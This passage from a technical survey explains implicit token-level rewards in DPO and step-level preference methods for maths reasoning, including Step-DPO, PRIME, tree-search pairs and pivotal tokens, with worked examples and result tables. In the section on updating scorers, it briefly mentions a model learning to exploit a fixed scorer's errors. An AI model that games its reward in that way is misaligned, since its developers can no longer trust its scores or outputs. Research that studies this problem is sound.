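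The starting value does not cancel when two segments start from different partial texts. For example, suppose two correct solutions had a 0.95 and a 0.50 chance of success before their last steps. Both last steps earn a reward of 1, but subtracting the starting values gives scores of 1 − 0.97 = 0.03 for the first and 1 − 0.62 = 0.38 for the second. A loss that compared these steps would favour the second only because its solution had been less likely to succeed. The proof that DPO can represent any token-level reward therefore requires both texts to start at the same point and run to the end. Two candidate next steps after the same earlier steps meet the first condition but not the second, so their scores also include the values of the texts they lead to.

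Labels on whole outputs don't show how the reward is spread over the tokens. If each correct step earned part of the reward and all the totals stayed the same, the labellers' choices, the best model and all its log-ratios would not change. A token's score therefore measures progress and is not an estimate of that token's own reward.

### Evidence on single tokens

These formulas describe the best model, which a trained model only approximates. To test the scores in practice, the researchers trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about whether to negotiate a job offer, and changed the offer from 38k for an entry-level position to 250k for a management position. The log-ratios changed on the tokens for both false details and stayed about the same on the others.

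The theory predicts this, but the paper gives only one illustration, with a few more in an appendix, and calls the evidence qualitative. It doesn't count how often the lowest-scoring token is the wrong one.

A second experiment tested a consequence of the telescoping sum. For an ideal DPO model, searching for the most probable text is the same as searching for the best trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. GPT-4 judged summaries of 256 held-out posts, and a beam search with 5 beams raised the model's win rate by 10–15% over a search with one beam. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. If the scores were accurate, a more thorough search should not lower the win rate, so the model had probably learned to overrate some long texts.

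### Scoring steps without step labels

Few groups could afford the roughly 800,000 human step labels used to train Lightman and colleagues' process reward model. Math-Shepherd, an automatic method from 2023, has a model continue the solution several times from each step and labels the step by how many continuations reach the right answer. This needs no annotators but takes a lot of computation. With ten steps and eight continuations per step, labelling one solution requires generating 80 continuations.

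In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) train a scorer without step labels, using only whether final answers are right. They define its score for a whole solution as β times the log-ratio. The score of a step is then β times the log-ratio summed over the tokens of that step. They call this an implicit process reward model.

Their justification is an identity for the running total after step $t$:

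$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t} \mid x)} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta} \mid y_{\le t}\big]$$

where $y_{\le t}$ is the solution up to step $t$ and $r(y)$ is the score of the finished solution. To see why it holds, note that $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the probability of the finished solution under the scorer divided by its probability under the reference model. Averaging over the reference model's endings replaces their reference probabilities with the scorer's, which add up to 1. Only the ratio for the first $t$ steps remains.

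The right-hand side has the same form as the value of a partial text, so the running total predicts the final score. But the identity holds for any two language models, even untrained ones, so it guarantees only that the step scores are consistent with the scorer's final scores, which may be wrong.

The prediction also gives more weight to the best endings than an ordinary average would, because of the exponential. If half the endings score 1 and half score 0, the ordinary average is 0.5. The formula gives 0.52 with β = 5, 0.62 with β = 1 and 0.97 with β = 0.05, the value in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. They argue that the average tends to underrate a step and the maximum tends to overrate it, so a number in between may be more accurate. But with scores this far apart and β = 0.05, the result is close to the maximum.

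Here is an example with three steps. An adult ticket costs £12 and a child's ticket costs half as much. What do two adults and one child pay? The log-likelihoods in the middle columns are invented, and β is 0.05.

| Step | Scorer | Reference model | Log-ratio | Step score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 ÷ 2 = 6 for the child | −5 | −9 | +4 | +0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 × 12 = 22 for the adults | −18 | −8 | −10 | −0.50 | −0.30 |
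| 22 + 6 = 28 in total | −6 | −8 | +2 | +0.10 | −0.20 |

Nobody marked the second step as wrong. If the method works, training on many other solutions with known final answers has made this kind of mistake less likely, and the log-ratio reflects that. The third step adds correctly to a wrong number and gets a slightly positive score.

To choose between solutions, Yuan and colleagues rate each one by its lowest step score. The solution here gets −0.50, so it would lose to a correct solution with step scores of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, which would get 0.10.

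### How well the scorers choose solutions

Any loss that uses the log-ratio as its final score can train such a scorer. DPO needs pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, takes each solution separately, with a loss of $-\log\sigma(r)$ if the answer is right and $-\log\sigma(-r)$ if it is wrong. In the ticket example, the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.20)$, or 0.60. Yuan and colleagues also tried two other preference losses, KTO and NCA.

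The scorers started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and their training data had 33,000 maths problems, each with eight solutions written by that model. For the test, three models each wrote 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each of 500 competition problems, and the scorer chose one. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, and its last column averages over the three models and three numbers of solutions.

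| Scorer | Mistral-7B, best of 64 | Llama-3.1-8B, best of 64 | Llama-3.1-70B, best of 64 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a single solution) | 9.6 | 44.6 | 63.2 | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B's own log-likelihood, no training | 18.4 | 52.2 | 71.0 | 45.8 |
| Math-Shepherd, on the same data | 26.8 | 52.8 | 68.8 | 47.8 |
| Implicit, KTO | 18.6 | 50.8 | 67.2 | 45.7 |
| Implicit, cross-entropy | 28.0 | 53.0 | 67.2 | 48.4 |
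| Implicit, DPO | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 | 50.4 |

The DPO scorer, which uses no step labels, is the best of these, and it also beat six publicly available reward models, the strongest of which averaged 49.1. Yuan and colleagues estimate that Math-Shepherd takes 38.8 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version, counting both data collection and training.

The other variants are less convincing. The KTO scorer averages below Math-Shepherd and no higher than the untrained model's log-likelihood, although Yuan and colleagues present all four variants as better than the baselines. Much of the improvement over a single solution therefore comes from the original model, and training with DPO adds about 5 points. A majority vote among the solutions beats both the KTO and the cross-entropy scorers, but weighting the votes by either scorer improves on the vote alone.

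Adding step labels from Math-Shepherd in a second round of training did not improve results. Yuan and colleagues warn against concluding that step labels are useless, since these were noisy and another training method might use them better.

The models that became good scorers got worse at solving problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 45.2% of the test problems before training, 25.8% after training as a scorer with DPO, and 28.6% after training as one with cross-entropy. The KTO version, which was the worst scorer, improved slightly to 46.6%. Likelihood displacement is a possible cause of the declines.

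Choosing among finished solutions tests the step scores only indirectly, since a scorer could choose well and still identify the wrong step as the error. ProcessBench tests more directly whether a model can find errors in solutions. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used it to evaluate a different way of avoiding step labels, which derives provisional labels from the final answer and allows for the errors this causes. The resulting model reached an average F1 score of 53.0%, against 28.9% for a model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels. Final answers thus contain a fair amount of information about where solutions go wrong, though the model still misses or misplaces many errors.

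### Updating the scorer during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model may learn to exploit the errors of a fixed scorer. Updating the scorer on the model's latest solutions should help, but an ordinary process reward model would need new step labels each time. An implicit scorer needs only labels for whether the final answers are correct, which a program can often check.

PRIME, which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on this advantage. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program checks their answers. PRIME updates the scorer on the same solutions with the cross-entropy loss. It then combines the scorer's token scores with the reward for the final answer to decide which tokens to make more likely.

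The combined signal uses a leave-one-out baseline, which compares each solution with the average of the others. Suppose four solutions earn outcome rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The first gets 1 − 1/3 = 0.67, and the second gets 0 − 2/3 = −0.67. Outcome rewards alone would give every token in a solution the same value, but adding the token scores lets the training signal vary within a solution. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), another survey, identifies this as PRIME's main advance over Yuan and colleagues, who had used the scores only to evaluate finished text.

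If we add up the token scores from some point to the end without discounting later ones, the sum telescopes again, to the final score minus the running total at that point. A token in a solution that was already going well therefore gets less credit for a good result than a token that helped correct a bad one.

Adding up future scores also adds up their errors. The paper on PURE, another method in the same survey, argues that this lets a model gain from a few steps whose scores are too high. Regular updates to the scorer should limit the problem in PRIME, because a text that scores well but ends in a wrong answer becomes training data for the next update.

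### Sensitivity to wording

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* gives a reason to expect errors in these scores. An explicit reward model computes its score from the hidden representation of the finished text, which tends to be similar for sentences with similar meanings. An implicit reward model computes its score from the probabilities of the specific tokens in the text.

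The paper, by Razin, Lin and colleagues, proves this in a simplified case where every answer is one token and training leaves the hidden representations unchanged. Suppose the training pairs prefer "Yes" to "No", and the model must then choose between "Sure" and "Never". Each training update changes the logits of "Yes" and "No" but not those of the other two words. The implicit rewards of "Sure" and "Never" therefore stay equal however long training lasts, and the model's accuracy on them is 50%, the same as guessing. An explicit reward model can rank them correctly if "Sure" has a similar representation to "Yes".

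With longer answers, implicit reward models can do worse than guessing. Razin, Lin and colleagues wrote four answers that agree with a statement and four that disagree, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds were perfect on the original answers. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models chose correctly only about 2% of the time. Making one phrase more likely can make others with the same meaning less likely, because phrases that could appear in the same context share a fixed total probability.

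They then trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on real preference data. The table shows how often each kind of reward model ranked new pairs correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Chat answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
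| Maths | Similar maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

In the third row, implicit reward models trained on chat did better than explicit ones on maths and code. This is the best evidence for implicit rewards, and it comes from their critics' experiment. The fifth row matters more for scoring solutions, because there even implicit models trained on maths did little better than guessing on maths problems from another source.

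These experiments scored whole outputs, so they don't establish how well implicit rewards work on individual steps. Yuan and colleagues' DPO scorer was trained only on solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but still chose well among solutions from Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, which is some evidence that a scorer can still work when a different model writes the solutions. PRIME's scorer should have less trouble with unfamiliar wording, because it keeps training on text from the model it scores.

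Razin, Lin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation for DPO's weaker results, which Swamy and colleagues, among others, had suggested. An implicit reward model is also a text generator, so it might judge badly wherever good answers are hard to write. They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, against 98.0% for the explicit model, yet it could not write a single valid route. A model can evidently judge answers well without being able to write them, which fits the poor problem-solving of Yuan and colleagues' best scorers.

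### A sigmoid for every piece

If each token has a meaningful score, one might ask why DPO adds all the scores together before applying the sigmoid. Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, apply it to smaller pieces instead. They divide each output into $m$ pieces of roughly equal length and compare the pieces in order:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[R(w_i) - R(l_i)]\big)$$

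where $w_i$ and $l_i$ are the $i$-th pieces of the preferred and dispreferred outputs, and $R$ is the log-ratio of a piece. With $m = 1$ this is ordinary DPO.

Suppose three pieces have margins of +2, −1 and 0. DPO adds them to get 1 and gives every piece the same weight in the gradient. The new loss gives each piece its own:

| Piece | Margin | Weight in DPO | Weight in Autoregressive DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
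| 1 | +2 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

A good first piece can no longer compensate for a bad second one. But the loss assumes that every piece of the preferred output is better than the piece at the same position in the other output, even though the labeller only compared the whole texts.

The value argument casts doubt on Oi and colleagues' claim that their loss keeps DPO's theoretical foundations. After the two outputs diverge, their pieces follow different partial texts, so the starting values do not cancel. Oi and colleagues treat two rewards as equivalent when they differ only by an amount that depends on the text before a token. Such rewards do lead to the same best next-token probabilities, but they can predict different choices between pieces that follow different texts. The loss is better understood as a new one that needs experimental support.

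Autoregressive DPO may also work for the simpler reason that its weights fall more slowly than DPO's as the margin grows. At the start of training, every margin is zero, every weight is 0.5, and the two methods have the same gradient. If the total margin grows to 3, spread evenly over 256 pieces, DPO's weight drops to 0.047. Each piece, however, has a margin of only about 0.012 and a weight of 0.497, about ten times DPO's. A DPO run with a smaller β might capture some of the same benefit, because its weight would also fall more slowly.

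In the main experiments, Oi and colleagues trained four models on grade-school maths problems with $m = 256$. The table shows accuracy on similar problems (GSM8K) and on 500 competition problems (MATH):

| Model | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, Autoregressive DPO | MATH, DPO | MATH, Autoregressive DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 64.4% | 68.1% | 18.0% | 21.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.0% | 78.3% | 39.8% | 41.2% |
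| Qwen-3-8B | 87.0% | 88.1% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 67.8% | 70.0% | 32.0% | 33.4% |

All eight results improved, which is unlikely to be chance alone, though three of the four gains on MATH amount to seven or eight questions. Results with two pieces were mixed, and the method beat DPO on every model and test only with 128 or more pieces. Oi and colleagues suggest that splitting a text into a few large pieces creates arbitrary breaks, but the breaks between 256 pieces rarely match the steps of the reasoning either.

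On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate of a Llama-3-8B model rose from 40.3% with DPO to 45.8% with 128 pieces, the number that worked best on this benchmark. This is slightly above SimPO's 44.7%, but with 256 pieces, the main setting for maths, the win rate was 44.6%, so the lead over SimPO depends on the number of pieces.

### Leaving out common words

*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* questions DPO's use of one β for all tokens, arguing that a few very common tokens take up much of the sum and carry little information about quality. In one conversation dataset, 69 distinct tokens made up 55.1% of all response tokens and 85.9% of the tokens shared by the two responses in a pair.

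To address this, the researchers make a fixed list of common token types and give them zero weight. They count the tokens in 4,000 training pairs, regardless of which output won, and list every type that makes up more than 0.2% of the total. For Llama-3, the list has about 50 types, such as "the", "and", commas and line breaks. These tokens stay in the model's context, but their log-ratios no longer count towards the margin. A shared prefix still cancels because each token has the same weight in both outputs.

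As a check on the premise, they edited responses and had an existing reward model rank the results:

| What the reward model saw | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Complete responses | 67.8% |
| Only the common tokens | 51.7% |
| Everything except the common tokens | 61.4% |
| Responses with as many random tokens removed | 56.7% |

The common tokens alone were almost useless for predicting human choices. This reasonably supports the premise, although testing commas and articles on their own is a poor test of what they contribute in a sentence.

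Masking modestly raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, from 49.7% to 52.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 50.4% to 53.1% for Llama-3-8B. Four earlier methods that treat tokens unequally did slightly worse, with win rates of 50.0% to 52.0% on Llama-3-8B. One of these, SePO, uses the implicit rewards of a DPO-trained model to select the 30% of tokens to train on.

The tests on Llama-3-8B with other masks make the result look fragile:

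| Kinds of token masked | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 50.4% |
| The 25 most common | 48.2% |
| The 50 most common | 53.1% |
| The 100 most common | 42.7% |
| 50 at random | 50.2% |
| 50 rare ones | 49.6% |

Masking the 25 most common tokens made the model worse than plain DPO, although it should have brought part of the benefit if the most common tokens only add noise. Masking 50 rare token types lowered the score by almost a point, when it should have changed very little. Several training runs for each mask would show whether the peak at 50 is real.

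A list based on frequency can also remove tokens that matter. The researchers' lists for three tokenisers all included several single digits, which often determine whether a calculation is right. The value argument also suggests that, with some weights set to zero, the token scores no longer telescope to the total reward, so the comparison leaves out any progress or damage that falls on a masked token.

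## From mid-2024: training on pairs of single reasoning steps

Training on whole solutions produces a rough score for each step, the log-ratio, as a by-product. Finding the step that went wrong and training on it is more direct. In 2024 several groups began building preference pairs from single reasoning steps, or from solutions that are identical before a chosen step and differ from there on.

### Correct steps in wrong solutions

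In the pencil problem from the first section, the model makes two correct calculations before it divides wrongly. Suppose a DPO pair contains this solution and a correct one that begins "There are 24 pencils in the boxes". The two differ from the first token, so no terms cancel in the loss. DPO's gradient gives every token of the dispreferred solution the same coefficient, so training penalizes the two correct steps with the same weight as the wrong division. If the first two steps had been identical in both solutions, they would have cancelled out of the loss.

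Good steps also appear in correct solutions, so the pushes for and against them partly average out over many pairs, which reduces the harm. But most datasets have only a few pairs per problem, and most of a long solution has nothing to do with the mistake. Labels on whole solutions are therefore noisy, and the noise probably gets worse as the reasoning gets longer.

In *Step-DPO*, Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) blame this noise for DPO's small gains in mathematics. They observe that the first error in most wrong solutions comes somewhere in the middle.

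### How Step-DPO builds its pairs

Step-DPO compares two candidates for step $k$, a correct one $s_w$ and an incorrect one $s_l$, which follow the same correct earlier steps $s_{<k}$. For one pair, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_w \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_w \mid x, s_{<k})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_l \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_l \mid x, s_{<k})}\right)$$

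A three-stage pipeline produces the pairs. Lai and colleagues illustrate it with the problem of finding the smallest positive integer $x$ such that $x + 4609$ and 2104 leave the same remainder when divided by 12.

1. **Error collection.** The model solves problems with known answers and numbers its steps, and a program keeps the solutions with wrong answers. Here the model correctly found that $x$ must be equivalent to 2104 − 4609 = −2505. In step 4 it decided to add 12 until the number became positive, and wrote −2505 + 12 × 210 = 30. The sum is actually 15. From 30 it concluded that $x$ is 6.
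2. **Step localisation.** GPT-4 or a person reads the solution until the first error. Step 4 becomes the dispreferred step.
3. **Rectification.** The model continues several times from the end of step 3. The program keeps the continuations that reach the right answer, 3, and takes the next step from one of them as the preferred step. In this case the model divided −2505 by 12, got a remainder of −9 and added 12 to get 3.

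A continuation can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, so GPT-4 or a person may also check the preferred step. This takes less human work because nobody has to write a correction, but having GPT-4 read every wrong solution costs money.

GPT-4 does more damage when it mistakenly flags a correct step than when it flags a step after the real error. If it flags a step after the error, the continuations start from text that already contains the error, so few reach the right answer and the pipeline discards most of these cases. If it flags a correct step, the model can easily produce another correct one, and the pair goes into the dataset and trains the model against good reasoning.

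The example also shows that Step-DPO can still penalize correct text. Adding multiples of 12 is a valid method, and the only mistake in the dispreferred step is the number 30. But the loss penalizes the whole step, including the sentence that explains the method.

### The same loss as DPO on shorter texts

Step-DPO applies the existing DPO loss to a new choice of pairs. Attaching the earlier steps to both candidates gives two solutions cut off after step $k$. The shared earlier steps cancel in the loss, so DPO on these cut-off solutions has the same loss and gradient as Step-DPO. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) similarly write in *Full-Step-DPO* that Step-DPO "resembles more of a data construction method".

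Both candidates start from the same earlier steps, so those steps drop out of the loss. Both also end at step $k$. If they continued, the two endings would add β times the difference between their log-ratios. In the example, the wrong solution goes on to reduce 30 to 6, which is correct arithmetic on a wrong number, and DPO on the complete solutions would train against that step too.

Training programs normally add an end-of-text token after a complete answer. If they also add one after each reasoning step, the model can learn to stop after a good step.

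### Gains of one to three points

Lai and colleagues collected about 10,000 pairs and trained models that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on 299,000 solutions. The results are now mainly of historical interest:

| Model | MATH before | MATH after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 52.9% | 54.1% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 54.8% | 55.8% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
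| Qwen1.5 32B | 54.9% | 56.9% | 90.0% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2 57B | 54.6% | 56.5% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 56.9% | 59.5% | 92.2% | 93.3% |
| Qwen2 72B | 61.7% | 64.7% | 92.9% | 93.9% |

Every model improved on MATH, by 1.0 to 3.0 points, and the two largest gained the most. For so few pairs this is a respectable result, but it includes whatever any preference training would have achieved. A separate comparison on MATH gave DPO and Step-DPO 5,000 pairs each:

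| Model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 54.8% | 55.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.1% |

The MATH test has 5,000 problems, so Step-DPO's lead is 40 problems for the smaller model and 80 for the larger. With a test of this size, the sampling error on a single accuracy figure is about 0.7 points, and results also vary between training runs. The larger model's lead of 1.6 points is probably real, but the smaller model's lead of 0.8 points could well be luck.

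The source of the preferred step made a similar difference. When GPT-4 rewrote the wrong steps, Qwen2 7B reached 55.1%, against 55.8% with steps it wrote itself. Lai and colleagues explain that GPT-4's wording is unlikely under the smaller model, which makes it hard to learn. The difference in style may also be a reason. If all the preferred steps are in GPT-4's style and all the dispreferred ones are in the model's own, training can widen the margin by favouring GPT-4's style, without teaching the model anything about the mistakes.

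On AIME, a set of 30 much harder competition problems, the fine-tuned Qwen2 72B went from one correct answer to three. Qwen2-72B-Instruct, the developer's own chat version, fell from five to four, although its MATH score rose from 69.4% to 70.8%. Changes of one or two problems are weak evidence of improvement or decline.

Later papers often use Step-DPO as a baseline but change the step labeler, which makes Step-DPO's scores hard to compare across papers. *Full-Step-DPO* reuses the released pairs and models, but *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) replaces GPT-4 with a Math-Shepherd-style process reward model, which judges a step by whether at least eight completions sampled from that point agree with a correct final answer.

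### Pairs from a search tree

Using a stronger model to judge steps is expensive, and it doesn't help when the problems are too hard for that model. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes tree search as a common alternative, because a search can estimate the quality of each step from what happens after it.

Xie, Goyal and colleagues published this idea a month before Step-DPO, in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (2024). Monte Carlo tree search is the planning method behind AlphaZero, a program that plays board games. Here the tree consists of partial solutions. The search repeatedly follows steps that look promising or that it has rarely tried, uses the model to generate new candidate steps, and passes the results back up the tree.

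Each partial solution $s$ gets a score

$$R(s) = O(s) + C(s)$$

where $O$ is 1 for a right final answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an unfinished solution. $C$ is the probability that the model itself gives to the solution being correct so far. The reward of a step is the change in $R$, and its Q value adds the discounted value of what the search found afterwards. For instance, suppose a step raises the model's confidence from 0.5 to 0.7 and leads to a partial solution worth 0.6. Without discounting, its Q value is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Another step lowers confidence to 0.4 and leads to a partial solution worth −0.5, for a Q value of −0.6.

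At each depth of the tree, the candidates with the highest and lowest Q values form a step pair. After training on these pairs, the updated model runs the next search. This method needs no human or GPT-4 judge, but the labels depend partly on the model's evaluation of its own work. If the model is overconfident in a particular kind of mistake, training can reinforce that mistake, though checking the final answer limits this effect. On MATH, where the starting model was weak, Xie and colleagues also added reference solutions to the search.

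To allow for unreliable labels, they use conservative DPO with a different error rate for each pair. If the search visited the preferred step $N_w$ times and the dispreferred one $N_l$ times, the assumed error rate is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{N_l}{N_w + N_l}$$

The loss is then lowest at a margin of $\log(N_w/N_l)$. If the search visited the preferred step 30 times and the dispreferred step 10 times, the target margin is 1.10. With equal visits it is zero. If the search visited the dispreferred step more often, the target is negative and the loss trains the model towards that step, against the label. This should be rare, since the search tends to return to steps with high Q values.

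The paper also gives a theoretical argument for running a new search after each round of training. Suppose the current model gives a certain bad answer a probability of at least $c$, but the source of the training pairs almost never produces that answer. Training can then reach zero loss without correcting the model, which may leave the best answer with a probability of at most $1 - c$. If the pairs come from the latest model, bad answers to which it gives high probability soon appear in the data. With $n$ bad answers, more than $n + 1$ rounds of perfect training are enough to put all the probability on the best one. There are far too many possible texts for this guarantee to be useful in practice, but the first half of the argument does describe a real weakness of fixed datasets.

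A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model gained 5.9 points on GSM8K, reaching 81.8%, and 5.8 points on MATH, reaching 34.7%. Those gains are relative to the fine-tuned starting model, so they combine the effects of step pairs, search and repeated rounds.

### Weighing pairs by the size of the difference

A search produces numbers, and turning them into a plain preference throws some of the information away. Step-APO, from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CPL*, puts the difference in value back into the loss:

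$$L_{\text{Step-APO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(m - \big[V(s_w) - V(s_l)\big]\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the Step-DPO margin, and $V(s_w)$ and $V(s_l)$ are the values of the partial solutions that end with each step. The weight of the pair in the gradient becomes σ(V(s_w) − V(s_l) − m). When training begins, $m$ is zero, and plain DPO would give every pair a weight of 0.5. With the values included, a pair with values of 0.6 and −0.4 has a weight of σ(1), or 0.73, and a pair with values of 0.1 and −0.1 has σ(0.2), or 0.55.

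Wang and colleagues derive the loss by taking the formula for token scores in the last section, solving it for the reward of a step, and putting the result into the Bradley-Terry model. But if only the final answer earns a reward, every intermediate step has a reward of zero, and the model predicts that any two of them are equally likely to be preferred. The labels contradict this, because the preferred step always has the higher value. In effect, Step-APO adds a target gap to DPO, as SimPO does, and sets it separately for each pair, which is sensible regardless of the derivation.

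The values come from a tree search over plans, in which each step says what to do next and only the last step carries out the calculation. A separate value model estimates how promising an unfinished plan is. Its estimates start out random, so the first round ran 200 simulations for each of 5,000 problems, and the second ran 100 for each of 15,000. These 2.5 million simulations take far more work than having GPT-4 read a few tens of thousands of solutions, but the method needs nothing from outside except the final answers. Errors in the value model now affect both the size and the direction of the update from each pair.

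Over two rounds, DeepSeekMath-7B-Base gained 10.5 points on GSM8K and 6.5 on MATH. It also gained 12.2 on HumanEval, a programming test, although it had trained only on mathematics. This transfer may support the choice to search over plans. However, the model started without instruction tuning, and each round included supervised fine-tuning, so the gains can't be attributed to Step-APO alone.

### Making errors on purpose

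All the methods so far have to locate a mistake or estimate the value of a step. *Step-Controlled DPO* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by starting from a correct solution and making the model go wrong after a chosen step.

The method produces wrong continuations by raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 1.4 changes them to about 0.83 and 0.17. Starting with a high temperature produced garbled text, so the temperature starts at 1.1 and rises by 0.05 with each step, up to 1.4. The program samples until a continuation reaches a wrong answer, then pairs that continuation with the rest of the correct solution. Training mixes these pairs with ordinary DPO pairs.

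Solutions are judged only by their final answers. This works if solutions with right answers seldom contain wrong steps. Lu and colleagues checked 87 solutions with right answers and found that only 2 of the 369 steps were wrong. That error rate is much lower than those Uesato and colleagues reported, probably because most of these solutions ran code for the calculations and a filter removed any that contained an apology or an error message.

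The location of the mistake is less certain, because the method only guarantees that there is no error before the chosen step. The continuation may be correct for several more steps before its first error, and DPO still penalizes those correct steps. Lu and colleagues also restrict the loss to the steps after the chosen one, but the earlier steps are identical in both solutions, so their terms would have cancelled anyway.

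Mistakes sampled at a high temperature may also differ from those the model makes in ordinary use. They are less likely under the model, which is when Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect is strongest. But the method is cheap to run because it needs neither GPT-4 nor a search. It beat DPO on three fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models, and a 20-billion-parameter model trained with it reached 58.1% on MATH.

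### A weight for every step

Xu and colleagues object that Step-DPO uses one step of each solution and ignores the others. Full-Step-DPO keeps complete solutions and gives each step its own weight. If $r_i$ is the score that a process reward model gives to step $i$, the weight is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}} \;\text{ in the preferred solution,} \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}} \;\text{ in the dispreferred one}$$

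where γ controls how uneven the weights are. Training multiplies each step's part of the DPO gradient by its weight. High-scoring steps of a correct solution get the strongest push upwards, and low-scoring steps of a wrong solution get the strongest push downwards.

The scores come from a process reward model whose training data takes very little compute to label. Xu and colleagues sample 32 solutions per problem and label every step in a solution 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Math-Shepherd instead samples continuations from every step. At 80 continuations per solution, as in the earlier example, Xu and colleagues avoid sampling 2,560 continuations per problem.

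These labels appear to bring back the original difficulty, since a correct first step in a wrong solution gets a 0. But similar first steps in correct solutions get a 1, and a scorer that learns from enough of both will predict the chance of success from that point. The scores are therefore sound in principle. The trouble is that a low chance of success doesn't mean the latest step was bad. The table applies the weights to the wrong pencil solution, using the chances from the previous section as the scores and γ = 5:

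| Step | Chance of a right answer afterwards | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6 = 24 | 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.03 |
| 24 + 8 = 32 | 0.80 | +0.20 | 0.01 |
| 32 ÷ 4 = 6 | 0.10 | −0.70 | 0.36 |
| 6 − 1 = 5 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.60 |

The two correct steps are barely penalized, a clear improvement over DPO. But the harmless subtraction is penalized more than the wrong division, because by then the solution is certain to fail. Weights based on how much each step changes the chance of failure would have singled out the division.

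As γ approaches zero, each step's weight in Xu and colleagues' method approaches one divided by the number of steps on its side of the pair. If the preferred side has four steps and the dispreferred side has eight, the weights approach 1/4 and 1/8. The result resembles DPO with averaging over steps, not quite the ordinary DPO that Xu and colleagues describe. Because the weights differ, a shared opening would not cancel as it does in ordinary DPO. The paper reports better results than DPO and Step-DPO on four models, with no step labels from people or GPT-4.

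### Down to single tokens

A step may contain dozens of tokens, of which only one is wrong. The technical report on phi-4, a language model that Microsoft released in December 2024, describes a search for pivotal tokens, which sharply change the model's chance of reaching the right answer. The search estimates this chance just before and just after a token by sampling continuations from both points. A token that lowers the chance from 0.70 to 0.25, for example, is pivotal. The preference pair uses everything before the pivotal token as the prompt, a single token that raises the chance as the preferred output, and a single token that lowers it as the dispreferred output.

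In the problem with 4609 and 2104, the calculation −2505 + 12 × 210 is correct until the model writes 30 instead of 15. Step-DPO still penalizes the whole step, including its correct parts. A pair of single tokens would solve this problem, because it could favour 15 over 30 without penalizing the explanation.

Estimating the chance of reaching a correct answer from each token takes a lot of sampling. With ten continuations per token, a 500-token solution would need 5,000 continuations. A program can avoid most of this work by first comparing the chance at the start and end of long stretches, then testing tokens within a stretch only if the chance has changed. However, it may miss a mistake that the model corrects within the same stretch. The estimates are also noisy. With ten continuations and a true chance of 0.5, the standard error is 0.16, so a small change could easily be luck.

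Likelihood displacement can occur even when each response is a single token. Razin and colleagues expect it when the preferred and rejected tokens have similar unembeddings, and two numbers in the same place in a calculation may well have similar unembeddings.

### GPO and its theorem

*GPO* (Guided Pivotal Optimization; Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same before-and-after comparison to whole steps. It defines the advantage $A$ of a step as the expected reward after the step minus the expected reward before it. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, this is the change in the chance of success. The model writes a solution, and a program samples four continuations from each step to estimate the advantages. The program takes the step with the highest advantage as the critical step, goes back to that point and samples new endings. One ending with a right answer and one with a wrong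 answer make a pair for DPO.

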